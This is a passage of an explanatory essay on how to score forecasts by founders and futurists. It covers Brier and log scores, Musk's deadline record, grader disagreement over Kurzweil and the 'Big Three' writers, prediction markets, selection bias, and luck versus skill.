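| Has no idea | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| Can tell the years apart | 20% | 70% | 0.05 | −0.26 |

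For the believer, each of the three misses adds 0.9², or 0.81, and the hit adds 0.1², or 0.01. The average is 2.44 ÷ 4 = 0.61, which is much worse than the score of the person who has no idea.

With both scores, forecasters can expect their best result by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but a worse 0.30 by saying 100%. Hit rates don't have this advantage, because anyone can raise their hit rate by predicting only things that are very likely to happen.

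The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme confidence. If a founder gives 99% rather than 90% to something that doesn't happen, the Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to 0.98, while the log penalty doubles, taking the score from −2.3 to −4.6. The log penalty for a wrong forecast made with certainty is infinite, so a single mistaken "definitely" would permanently ruin a founder's log score. This makes the Brier score more practical for public remarks.

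The bigger obstacle is that founders rarely state probabilities. A scorer could decide that "very confident" means 90% and "probably" means 65%, but the score would depend partly on those guesses.

### Does Musk meet half his dates?

Musk's 2024 statement that he aims for dates he has a 50% chance of meeting is an exception, because it gives a probability for his dated predictions in general.

The right test of that statement is calibration, which means checking whether about half of the predictions came true on time. The Brier score can't test it, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the claim comes true. Musk would get 0.25 whether he met every date or none.

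Greenberg and M. counted 7 of Musk's 43 predictions as met on time, or 16%. The 95% interval is roughly 8% to 30%. If Musk had an even chance of meeting each date, and the predictions were independent, he would meet seven or fewer less than once in 200,000 tries.

The predictions are not independent, since several concern the same technologies. But even if the 43 contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the upper end of the interval would still be about 36%. Some of the predictions concern matters outside Musk's companies, such as COVID, where he may not have been applying his rule about dates. Counting only those about Tesla, cars and SpaceX gives 4 out of 27, with an interval of about 6% to 32%. The New York Times's larger count, which NDTV summarised, implies a hit rate of about 35% for settled goals, with an interval of about 30% to 40%. All of these intervals exclude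 50%, though the Times's doesn't allow for the many goals that it could not verify.

If half of the outcomes came early and half came late, the median slip factor would be 1. In New Space Economy's data, the median is about 2.7 for completed SpaceX projects whose dates Musk gave personally, but there are only four of these.

The implications for Musk's judgment are less clear, because he has described his dates in different ways. At Tesla's 2018 shareholder meeting, where Fortune (2018) counted at least 30 predictions about timing, he advised the audience to "put some sandbag on future dates" and explained, "I kind of say when I think it can occur." The date when something *can* occur is close to the earliest possible date, and anyone who announces such dates should expect to miss most of them. If Musk was announcing dates of this kind, a hit rate of 16% is about what we would expect, and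 his mistake was describing them six years later as 50% estimates.

The fairest test would use only predictions Musk made after the 2024 statement. Several of those on MuskOmeter's list are due at the end of 2026, including volume production of Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab robotaxi and unsupervised driving in about a dozen US states.

### How graders disagree

Most of Musk's business predictions include a date or a number, which limits how much graders can disagree. Graders can disagree much more about broader predictions. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, with detailed forecasts of life in 2009 and 2019, and graders have given his predictions very different scores.

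Kurzweil's admirers often say he is right 86% of the time. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, whom the programmer Dan Luu quotes, reported that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 "essentially correct", which matches Kurzweil's own assessment. Luu checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and put the accuracy at 7%. The researcher Stuart Armstrong recruited panels of volunteers to grade the forecasts in Kurzweil's 1999 book on a five-point scale from true to false.

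| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, as cited by Diamandis | 147 for 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| A second group of volunteers | The same set | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's later panel | 105 for 2019 | More than half plainly false |
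| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% correct |

The gap between 86% and 42% comes mostly from how the graders read the predictions, because both figures cover the same book's forecasts for 2009. Lateness explains a small part of the gap, since the 12 "essentially correct" predictions were off by a year or two and Kurzweil's score would be 78% without them. The poor result for 2019 probably has more to do with the predictions themselves. Armstrong organised the grading for both years and used the same scale, but the 2019 predictions looked 20 years ahead instead of ten.

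Luu's 7% reflects both causes, since he graded a different list and appears to have read it more strictly. However, he gave the software engineer Steve Yegge 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, so he doesn't mark everyone as a failure. Caplan's predictions were very cautious, which is one reason raw scores can't be used to rank forecasters.

A smaller exercise shows that interpretation alone can change a forecaster's score. Before recruiting the volunteers, Armstrong picked ten of the 2009 predictions at random and judged five at least partly true. Another reader graded the same ten and accepted only two. One prediction was that cables would be disappearing and computer parts would communicate by short-range wireless. Armstrong marked it weakly true because wireless had spread, although his own office was full of cables. The other reader marked it false because wired mice, screens and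 printers were still more common. He explained that he required every part of a prediction to be basically right, whereas Armstrong gave credit if most of it was.

Graders can also change the score by splitting a sentence into separate predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Scored as one prediction, this is false. Armstrong's exercise counted it as two, and at least one volunteer marked the first part false and the second part true, so Kurzweil got credit for saying that local roads would stay mostly conventional.

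Sometimes graders don't know the facts. The reader who accepted two of the ten predictions said he would have rejected one of them if Armstrong had not linked to a news story showing that the technology existed.

### Using several graders, and keeping them blind

Having several people grade each claim shows which verdicts depend on the grader. For the 2019 forecasts, 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments, scoring each claim from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The standard deviation of a claim's scores averaged 0.97, where 0 would mean complete agreement and 2 an even split between 1 and 5. All the graders rejected five predictions, mostly about virtual reality. They disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue" (standard deviation 1.7). Scorers should report a claim with that much spread as disputed, because an average near the middle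 would hide that many graders thought it clearly true and many thought it clearly false.

Adding more graders can't remove a bias they all share. Armstrong's volunteers knew whose predictions they were grading, and most had answered a call in the same online community. Blind grading helps reduce this bias by removing the founder's name, rewriting each claim in neutral words, and mixing it with claims by rivals and sceptics. Many graders will still recognise the claim about a million robotaxis, so it also helps to have one person write the test for each claim without looking up the outcome and someone else collect the evidence.

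One of Armstrong's readers suggested a useful check on the graders. Half of them would see the original claim, for example that a technology is ubiquitous, and the other half would see its opposite, that the technology is *not* ubiquitous. If 60% of each group agreed with what they read, the total would be 120%, which is impossible if both groups are applying the same standard. The graders would be tending to agree with whatever they are shown, and the founder's score would be too high.

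## Comparing a forecast with what others expected

Bryan Caplan had the best hit rate in Luu's review of forecasters, having won all 23 of his settled bets. Caplan waits for someone to state an extreme opinion, turns it into a precise bet and takes the safe side, usually at even odds. In 2008, for example, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020. He won because Britain didn't leave until the end of January 2020. Luu notes that someone using this method can't forecast a big change until it is already very likely.

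A contrarian who is right only 20% of the time could still be useful to an investor looking for the next Tesla, if everyone else had given the same claims a 5% chance. Musk's 16% hit rate in Greenberg and M.'s count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what others expected. If informed people gave his predictions a 5% chance on average, more came true than they expected, but if they gave them 40%, far fewer did.

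### Measuring skill

Skill is how much better a forecaster scores than a baseline on the same questions. Suppose the consensus gives each of ten claims a 5% chance, a contrarian gives each 40%, and two come true.

| | Consensus (5%) | Contrarian (40%) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (average) | (2 × 0.95² + 8 × 0.05²) ÷ 10 = 0.1825 | (2 × 0.6² + 8 × 0.4²) ÷ 10 = 0.20 | Consensus |
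| Log score (total) | 2 ln 0.05 + 8 ln 0.95 = −6.40 | 2 ln 0.4 + 8 ln 0.6 = −5.92 | Contrarian, by 0.48 |

The contrarian has positive skill on the log score but negative skill on the Brier score, because the log score depends on ratios and the Brier score depends on the gap in percentage points. The actual rate was two out of ten, or 20%, so the contrarian's estimate was 20 points too high and the consensus estimate was 15 points too low. But the contrarian's estimate was twice the actual rate, while the consensus estimate was a quarter of it.

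The difference in log scores also shows how much money the contrarian would have made by betting at the consensus odds. Suppose that, on each claim in turn, they put 40% of their money on "yes" and 60% on "no". A claim that comes true multiplies the money by 8 (0.40 ÷ 0.05), and a claim that fails leaves 63% of it (0.60 ÷ 0.95). After two successes and eight failures, $100 has become $162, and the natural logarithm of 1.62 is 0.48.

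This makes the log score more suitable for rare events with large payoffs, such as a start-up's success. Someone who gives 1% instead of 10% to a company that succeeds has made a very expensive mistake, because they would have refused to invest even at odds of 50 to 1. The log score penalizes the 1% forecast twice as much as the 10% forecast, while the Brier score penalizes it only about a fifth more. To avoid the log score's infinite penalties, a scorer can treat probabilities below 1% as 1% and those above 99% as 99%.

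Ten claims are too few to show who is the better forecaster. If only one had come true, the contrarian would have lost on both scores and turned $100 into $13. If three had, the contrarian would have won on both. Even if the claims were independent and each really had a 20% chance of coming true, one or none would come true about 38% of the time.

An overconfident contrarian's forecast can still be useful when combined with other people's. In this example, averaging the contrarian and consensus forecasts gives 22.5%, which does better than either one on both scores.

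Musk's record looks worse when scored this way. If he gave each of Greenberg and M.'s 43 predictions a 50% chance, as his 2024 remark about his dates implies, his average log score is −0.69. A consensus that gave each of them a 5% chance would have scored better, at −0.53. Musk would have beaten the consensus only if it had given each prediction a chance of about 1.5% or less. On the Brier score, he would lose even to someone who gave every prediction a 0% chance. He may well have picked projects that others underrated, but his dates deserved much less confidence than 50%.

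### Finding out what people expected

Finding the consensus for a real forecast made ten years ago is much harder than assuming one of 5% in an example. The best source is a survey that put the same question to informed people at the time. Even KPMG's 2016 survey of car executives doesn't quite do this. It found that 62% believed battery cars would fail, which is not the same as a 62% chance of failure, because each executive might have been nearly certain or only slightly inclined to that view. A scorer who knows the outcome may also pick the old survey that now looks most foolish. Asking experts today what they believed in 2016 would be worse, since people tend to remember having expected what happened.

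Official outlooks, such as a government agency's projection of car sales, are useful because they give numbers and dates, but many are scenarios rather than forecasts. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made this distinction in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, writing that a "surprise-free projection" could be more likely than any other single path and still be very unlikely (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). When an agency published several scenarios, the scorer should use the one the agency treated as central at the time, because almost any founder would look accurate by comparison with the scenario that turned out furthest from reality.

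Share prices are available for every trading day, but it is hard to infer a specific forecast from them. At the start of 2020, short sellers (investors who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply) had bets against more than 20% of Tesla's stock, compared with a normal 3% to 8%, according to Tri States Public Radio (2020). These bets don't show that the market expected Musk to miss his delivery forecast for that year, because an investor could believe that Tesla would deliver 500,000 cars and still think the shares too expensive. Heavy shorting is also evidence of disagreement rather than consensus, since somebody bought every share that the short sellers sold.

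*The Musk Credibility Market* (2026), a blog post, accepts that many traders have lost money shorting Tesla, but argues that betting against Musk's actual claims would have paid remarkably well. The rise in Tesla's shares could easily lead someone to conclude that the short sellers were wrong about the technology, when many of them were betting only on the price.

Personal bets are more precise, because the stakes imply a probability. Someone who risks $3 to win $1 should believe they have at least a 75% chance of winning. However, people mostly remember the bets that embarrassed someone, and the account of the terms often comes from the winner. For example, in *Elon Musk bet me $1 million*, Nolan (2025) reported a claim by the writer and podcaster Sam Harris that Musk bet him $1 million that the US would not see 35,000 cases of Covid. If Harris is right, the bet is stronger evidence of what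 Musk believed than a casual tweet would be. But this is one side's account, published about five years later, and a bet between two people can't show what most experts expected.

Prediction markets, where people trade on whether an event will happen, avoid most of these problems because they give a price at a known time for a precisely worded claim. The scorer still has to choose which day's price to use, and a price from just before the deadline will nearly always look accurate. These markets have also covered Musk's claims only recently, so they can't provide a baseline for his 2006 plan.

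### Grading difficulty afterwards

When nobody recorded what people expected, a scorer can ask graders to estimate how surprising each prediction was. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, began the most thorough attempt to do this. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted to test people who had not become famous for being right about the future. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he remembered them being called the "Big Three".

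Arb Research, the firm Karnofsky commissioned, gathered 475 files of the writers' essays, books and interviews and searched them for predictions about technology. The files covered about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and Arb ignored their fiction. Arb and its contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky's results cover only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

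Arb also rated difficulty from 1 to 5:

1. Common knowledge at the time
2. What most experts expected
3. A guess that followed an existing trend
4. A bigger change than the trend implied, or an unusually specific claim
5. "Prescient", because there was no trend to follow

In the table, "hard" means a rating of 4 or 5. The hit rates leave out the ambiguous predictions and near misses.

| Author | All: right / wrong / unclear | Hit rate | Hard: right / wrong / unclear | Hit rate on hard claims |
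|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 44% | 10 / 11 / 7 | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 47% | 14 / 10 / 4 | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 32% | 1 / 16 / 1 | 6% |

Asimov's best predictions are impressive. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground.

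Oddly, Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on hard predictions than on their predictions overall. This could be chance, since there were so few hard predictions, but it could also be hindsight. The top difficulty rating is "prescient", a word people normally use for predictions that came true, so a grader who knows the outcome may hesitate to give it to a failed prediction. That would move successes into the hard group and keep failures out. Heinlein did worse on hard predictions than overall, so any such bias was too weak to reverse the gap in his case.

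Difficulty ratings can also change on a second look. Clarke predicted in 1964 that within perhaps 50 years a person could do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Arb first rated this as hard and later lowered it to 3, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer repeated part of the grading with a language model, using one newspaper article by Asimov. The model found ten predictions that matched Arb's and gave seven of them the same score for accuracy. Spicer did not try to automate the difficulty ratings, which he expected to be trickier. A better method would have graders rate difficulty using only sources from before the prediction, and have other people check the outcomes.

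The record of *The Year 2000* lacks the same baseline. Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was 2 or better. The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives received some of the worst.

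Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked experts in 1967 how likely these 100 innovations were, so we can't know how hard they were to predict. The forecasters' confidence is easier to judge. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and gave them even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities of about 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they thought each item on the main list was more than 83% likely.

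If Kahn and Wiener did give each of the 100 forecasts a 90% to 95% chance, their Brier score would be between 0.45 and 0.50. Giving every forecast a 50% chance would have produced a better score, 0.25. They would therefore have negative skill against a baseline that required no knowledge of technology, even though they may have known more about it than most of their readers.

Albright concluded that forecasters should look for sustained trends in underlying technologies, especially where falling costs allow more people to experiment and contribute. These trends can also serve as a baseline for judging contrarian forecasts. If extending a trend would have produced the same forecast, the forecaster deserves less credit for it, however unusual it sounded.

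### Are these records fine or poor?

Arb concluded in Leech (2022), *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky calls their record "fine". He considers Asimov quite impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and thinks that together they did about as well as one would expect from thoughtful people making casual guesses. Luu considers this assessment far too generous. In his own review of futurists listed on Wikipedia, the best of those he could score got only 10% of their predictions right.

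Part of the disagreement is about how to count near misses. Karnofsky leaves them out of the hit rate, whereas Luu says they are misses. Arb put near misses and ambiguous predictions in one category. Counting that whole category as wrong would lower the overall hit rates to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Luu accepts that the three would still do much better than the futurists he reviewed.

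Luu also objects that Arb credited statements too vague to be false. One was that society "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity. Others were that a trend already under way would become somewhat more important. Removing such statements would probably lower the hit rates further, but it is hard to say by how much without regrading the whole list.

Luu's most important objection is that Kurzweil's successes were mostly safe predictions. If two people each make 40 safe predictions and get seven right, and the second also makes 22 bold predictions that all fail, Luu says the second deserves no extra credit for boldness. Calculating the hit rate on hard predictions separately, as Arb did, shows whether a forecaster fits this description. By Arb's ratings, Heinlein does, with one success in 17 hard predictions, but Asimov and Clarke don't.

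Karnofsky and Luu also treat overconfidence differently. Karnofsky thinks people often get 40% to 50% of interesting predictions right but present them with too much certainty. He counts this as a separate fault and still considers the predictions useful. Luu considers overconfidence one cause of bad predictions, along with shallow knowledge and a failure to learn from mistakes.

Finally, Karnofsky and Luu use the records for different purposes. Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and he wants to know whether people should dismiss long-range forecasts altogether. A forecaster who gets half of the hard questions right is worth listening to. Luu wants to know which methods produce accurate forecasts, which is a more demanding test. On the evidence, Karnofsky is right that Asimov and Clarke should not be dismissed. But he admits he has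 no clear benchmark for "fine", and without one we can't tell how skilled they were.

### Betting against Musk's deadlines

Prediction markets can supply the missing benchmark of what others expected for newer claims. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents implies a chance of about 12%. By January 2026, Polymarket had 53 markets about Musk and Kalshi had 46, according to *People Are Making Thousands on Betting Websites* (Small, 2026), which summarises an NBC News report.

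The report's main example is David Bensoussan, who made more than $36,000 on 12 bets related to Musk. He bet correctly, for example, that Tesla would not release unsupervised self-driving software by the end of 2025. He also staked nearly $10,000 that Musk would not carry out his threat to form a political party, and made a 10% return. He therefore paid about 91 cents for each dollar of payout, which means the market price already implied only about a 9% chance that Musk would form the party. One win at those odds is very weak evidence of skill.

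Bensoussan was also 51st on Polymarket's list of its most profitable users, according to an NBC report quoted in *The Musk Credibility Market*. Journalists find people like him because they won. The Week's *Gambling on everything* mentions another doubter, the tax economist Alan Cole, who put his life savings of $342,195 into Kalshi bets against DOGE, Musk's project to cut federal spending. The size of that bet shows how confident Cole was, but not how often such bets pay. Some stories about winners are false. Masnick (2026), in *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth*, discusses a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that influencers working for Polymarket had faked winning bets.

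A fair test would include every market on Musk's deadlines, take each price on a fixed day, such as a month before the deadline, and compare the average price with the share of contracts that paid out. If contracts costing 20 cents paid out 20% of the time, traders had already allowed for his lateness, and betting against him would earn nothing on average. If they paid out only 5% of the time, traders were still too trusting. The stories about winning bettors don't include this comparison.

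The exact wording of a market matters as much as its price. Polymarket users staked $7.2 million on whether Tesla would launch a robotaxi service by the end of June 2025. Tesla's Austin service began that month, roughly when Musk had said it would. But Hetzner (2025) explained in *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week* that the contract required a service open to the public and excluded one limited to invited riders. Hours before the deadline, the price had fallen to about 2 cents, which implied a chance of about 2%. A scorer who used that figure as the baseline for whether Tesla would launch *any* robotaxi service would badly misread what traders believed.

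Musk had also influenced the price. Tangermann reports in *Elon Musk Haters Have Found a Hilariously Easy Way to Make Money* that the odds tripled to about 40% after Musk called the bet a "money-making opportunity". The service did not open to the general public until well after the deadline, so the higher odds made the market's forecast worse, raising its Brier penalty from about 0.02 to 0.16. The price from before he spoke is the better one to compare with Musk's forecast, because the later price already includes it.

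## Picking successes after the fact

A founder with no skill can beat the consensus on every question in a sample if whoever compiled it chose the questions he had got right. This selection after the fact can distort a founder's record in three ways.

Writers may pick a founder because he succeeded, studying Musk rather than Henrik Fisker, whose electric car company went bankrupt. They may pick the predictions that came true, quoting the 2006 plan for Tesla but not the aim of installing 1,000 solar roofs a week. Or they may pick the fields where he did well, discussing electric cars and rockets but not Covid. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. Reading every Tesla earnings call prevents a writer from choosing only the successful predictions, but the writer has still chosen a company that has so many calls only because it survived.

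Success stories can mislead people even when they know the stories were selected. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, participants saw successful firms founded either only by college dropouts or only by graduates, then bet on a new firm. Those who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout's firm than those who had seen graduates, even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased. Liu and De Rond (2016) write in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, a review of management research, that people more readily accept bad luck as an explanation for failure than good luck as an explanation for success.

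### Why a correct bold call can be a bad sign

Jerker Denrell of Warwick Business School and Christina Fang of New York University argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a big hit, may be a sign of poor forecasting ability. In their model, extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who sees a very encouraging signal should usually expect a less extreme result than the signal suggests. Someone who overreacts to signals will predict extremes more often and get more of them right, but will make larger errors overall.

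Suppose, for example, that the popularity of new products follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a hit is anything above 2, so about 228 products in 10,000 are hits. Two forecasters see the same market test for each product. The test result equals the product's true popularity plus a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any unusual result is error, so the careful forecaster halves each result. The other takes it at face value.

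| Per 10,000 products | Careful forecaster | Forecaster who overreacts |
|---|---|---|
| Products predicted to be hits | 23 | 786 |
| Correct predictions of a hit | 14 | 145 |
| Share of predicted hits that came true | 61% | 18% |
| Typical error (root mean square) | 0.71 | 1.00 |

If the two types are equally common, the overreacting type makes 91% of the correct predictions of a hit. Even if only one forecaster in ten overreacts, that type still makes slightly more than half of them. An award for spotting a hit would therefore usually go to the worse forecaster. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* also warns that "forecaster of the year" awards may go to "a procession of cranks".

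Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments, and the results were consistent with the model. People who made wild bets that paid off were remembered for those successes but were, on average, the worst predictors, according to the Harvard Business Review's introduction to its 2013 interview with Denrell, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Warwick Business School quotes Denrell as saying that the wild predictions came from people who tolerated risk and didn't mind differing from others.

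Denrell and Fang's real-world evidence is three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. According to a critical post on the trading blog Daily Speculations, they treated a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and applied the same cut-off to outcomes. Forecasters who correctly called more extreme outcomes tended to have larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53. The analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

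Denrell gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who came closest to the actual outcome in the last period of the data. He was one of the few to predict high inflation, which he credited to a visit to a California jeans producer that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

### How much the study proves

The Daily Speculations writer objects that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and wonders whether Denrell and Fang left out periods that didn't fit. The post contains no evidence that they did, but three years is a short time to judge how well anyone forecasts rare events. Those years may also have favoured some forecasters over others. *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that some forecasters do relatively better in calm periods and others in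 volatile ones.

A larger study, *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance* by Deaves, Lei and Schröder, supports the mechanism. It analysed more than 20,000 forecasts of the German stock index made between 2003 and 2010. The forecasters whose predictions varied most had the largest squared errors. Leaving out the 70% of forecasters whose predictions had varied most over the previous 12 months made the panel's average more accurate. Measured by squared error, that average beat a simple historical average by 4.4%, while the full panel's advantage from February 2004 was about 1%. However, the study tested extreme forecasts in general, not specifically the ones that came true.

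The Daily Speculations post also argues that the result is partly built into the measure, because people who make many extreme forecasts will tend to have large errors. Deaves and colleagues reply that this isn't inevitable, since someone with perfect foresight would also make extreme forecasts in a volatile market. But the objection exposes a limit of the 0.53 correlation, which doesn't show whether correct extreme calls are a bad sign in themselves or only a sign that someone makes many extreme calls. Among forecasters who made the same number of extreme calls, we would expect those with more successes to be better.

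For this reason Denrell goes too far when he says that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". In the example above, 61% of the careful forecaster's bold calls came true, compared with 18% of the other's. The share of bold calls that succeed is a good guide to competence, though the number of successes is misleading. To calculate the share, a scorer needs to know about the failures.

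The study concerned interest rates and inflation rather than technologies, so applying it to founders requires some extrapolation. The economists all answered the same questions on the same dates and could do little to affect the outcomes, whereas founders choose their own questions and can help make their forecasts come true. Denrell says that he and Fang used the survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. Founders do have one, so they may well make extreme calls more often than the economists did, but the survey data can't show how much more often.

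Forecasting further ahead could make overreaction worse. Halperin and Mazlish studied average economic forecasts from 89 countries, some dating back to 1989. At every horizon, unusually high forecasts were too high and unusually low ones too low. Forecasters revised their forecasts too little when looking a year ahead or less, but too much at two years or more, which is closer to the horizon of most technology bets.

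Perhaps the most important objection is that average accuracy may be the wrong measure. A venture investor can afford many failures if one success pays for them all. Suppose backing each product in the example costs $1 and a hit returns $20. An investor who follows the overreacting forecaster spends $786 and receives about $2,900, for a profit of roughly $2,100. An investor who backs only the careful forecaster's 23 predicted hits makes a profit of about $260.

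But the careful forecaster could do better by giving probabilities. At these odds, any product with more than a 5% chance of being a hit is worth backing. That includes every product with a test result above about 1.7, so the investor would back everything the overreacting forecaster liked, plus some other products, and earn more. Large payoffs can therefore justify bold bets without justifying overconfident forecasts. A founder can reasonably start a company that he expects to fail, as Musk says he did with Tesla.

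### The forecaster's dilemma

People often examine forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts this way can make the best available forecaster look worse than someone who always predicts an extreme.

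A simulation generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part exactly. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run average, which was zero, and always predicted that. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast, which was 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

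| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average error was about four times the perfect forecaster's. But on the highest 5%, the extremist came first.

The same thing happened with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model best at forecasting growth over the whole period lost its lead when they scored only the weakest 10% or so of quarters. For inflation, scoring only the highest quarters made all four models seem better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter, which makes no sense.

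Asking who foresaw the success of electric cars is an unreliable way to judge technology forecasters. A person who predicts that every new technology will replace the old one would pass that test easily, but would have been just as confident about fuel cells. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the resulting incentive to exaggerate. If the predicted extreme doesn't happen, nobody checks the forecast, and if it does, the forecaster benefits greatly.

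How much this matters depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made a large enough part of the outcome predictable, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme outcomes. A correct bold forecast is decent evidence of insight if informed people can foresee most of what will happen to a technology, but much weaker evidence if a lot depends on chance. The wide disagreement about electric cars and reusable rockets suggests that chance mattered, although some of the doubters may have reasoned badly.

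A scorer can avoid the dilemma by grouping predictions by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened. Studying all of Musk's boldest forecasts is fair if the scorer includes the ones that failed. Studying only his forecasts of technologies that turned out to be revolutionary is unfair, because that sample leaves out every revolution he predicted that never happened.

### How far luck can go

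Suppose 1,000 founders have no special skill, and each bold call they make has an independent 10% chance of coming true. If each founder names four calls in advance, each has a 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, chance of getting all four right. We would expect 0.1 of the 1,000 founders to do this, so a real founder who did it would be very impressive.

Now suppose that each founder makes 20 calls, and we look only at the successes. The chance of having at least four is one minus the chances of having none, one, two or three:

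1 − 0.122 − 0.270 − 0.285 − 0.190 = 0.133

About 133 founders in 1,000 would have four or more successes, which is 1,330 times as many as before. The luckiest founder would probably have at least seven. A journalist who interviewed only that founder would hear of seven bold forecasts that came true, and might find it very hard to believe they were luck.

We can use the same arithmetic to measure how strongly a record suggests skill. Suppose a skilled founder's bold calls succeed 20% of the time instead of 10%. The last column of the table shows how many times as likely each record is for a skilled founder as for one who is merely lucky.

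| Record | Unskilled (10%) | Skilled (20%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four calls named in advance, all successful | 0.01% | 0.16% | 16 |
| At least four successes in 20 calls | 13.3% | 58.9% | 4.4 |
| Exactly four successes and 16 failures | 9.0% | 21.8% | 2.4 |

Someone who hears about the four successes but not the 16 failures may think the evidence favours skill by 16 to 1. The full record favours it by only 2.4 to 1.

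These numbers depend on the assumed 10% and 20%, and real founders do not make a fixed number of equally difficult calls. Their calls are also rarely independent, which matters a great deal when a founder has succeeded in more than one field.

### Does success in several fields prove skill?

Musk's admirers can reply that luck could easily explain one success, but not three in unrelated fields. If ventures in electric cars, batteries and rockets each had an independent 10% chance of success, only about one in 1,000 founders who tried all three would succeed in all of them.

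It is fairer, though, to treat electric cars and batteries as one bet on electrification. The battery is a large part of an electric car's cost, so someone who is right about falling battery prices is likely to be right about the cars too. Tesla's demand for batteries also helped create the industry that made them cheaper.

Whether a rocket stage can survive its return to Earth has almost nothing to do with the price of lithium-ion cells, so electrification and reusable rockets are close to independent as forecasts about the *direction* of technology. If a founder has a 10% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting both right is about 1%, or ten founders in 1,000.

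The forecasts are much more closely linked if they are read as predictions that Musk's own companies would *deliver*. He put his own money into both companies, ran both, and could use the same management methods and recruit people who admired his earlier work. Success at one company made it easier to raise money for the other. Denrell argues that, in general, a firm that has had a lucky year starts the next one with an advantage. If the first company has a 10% chance of success, and its success raises the second's chance from 10% to 30%, both will succeed 3% of the time instead of 1%.

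Multiplying probabilities can give a badly wrong answer even when the links between outcomes are less obvious. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyzes forecasts by 6,608 people in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament for forecasting world events. Among the most accurate tenth, three forecasters were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, about 20 times the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. Among the top third, three forecasters were all right on 64.5% of questions, compared with the 55.5% expected under independence. This is only an analogy for Musk's record, because the forecasters were different people answering the same question and he is one person with several projects. But three projects with the same owner have at least as much reason to succeed or fail together as those forecasters did.

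Two linked successes can still reflect skill rather than luck. If Musk's methods were responsible for both, they are evidence of his skill at building companies, but not at forecasting.

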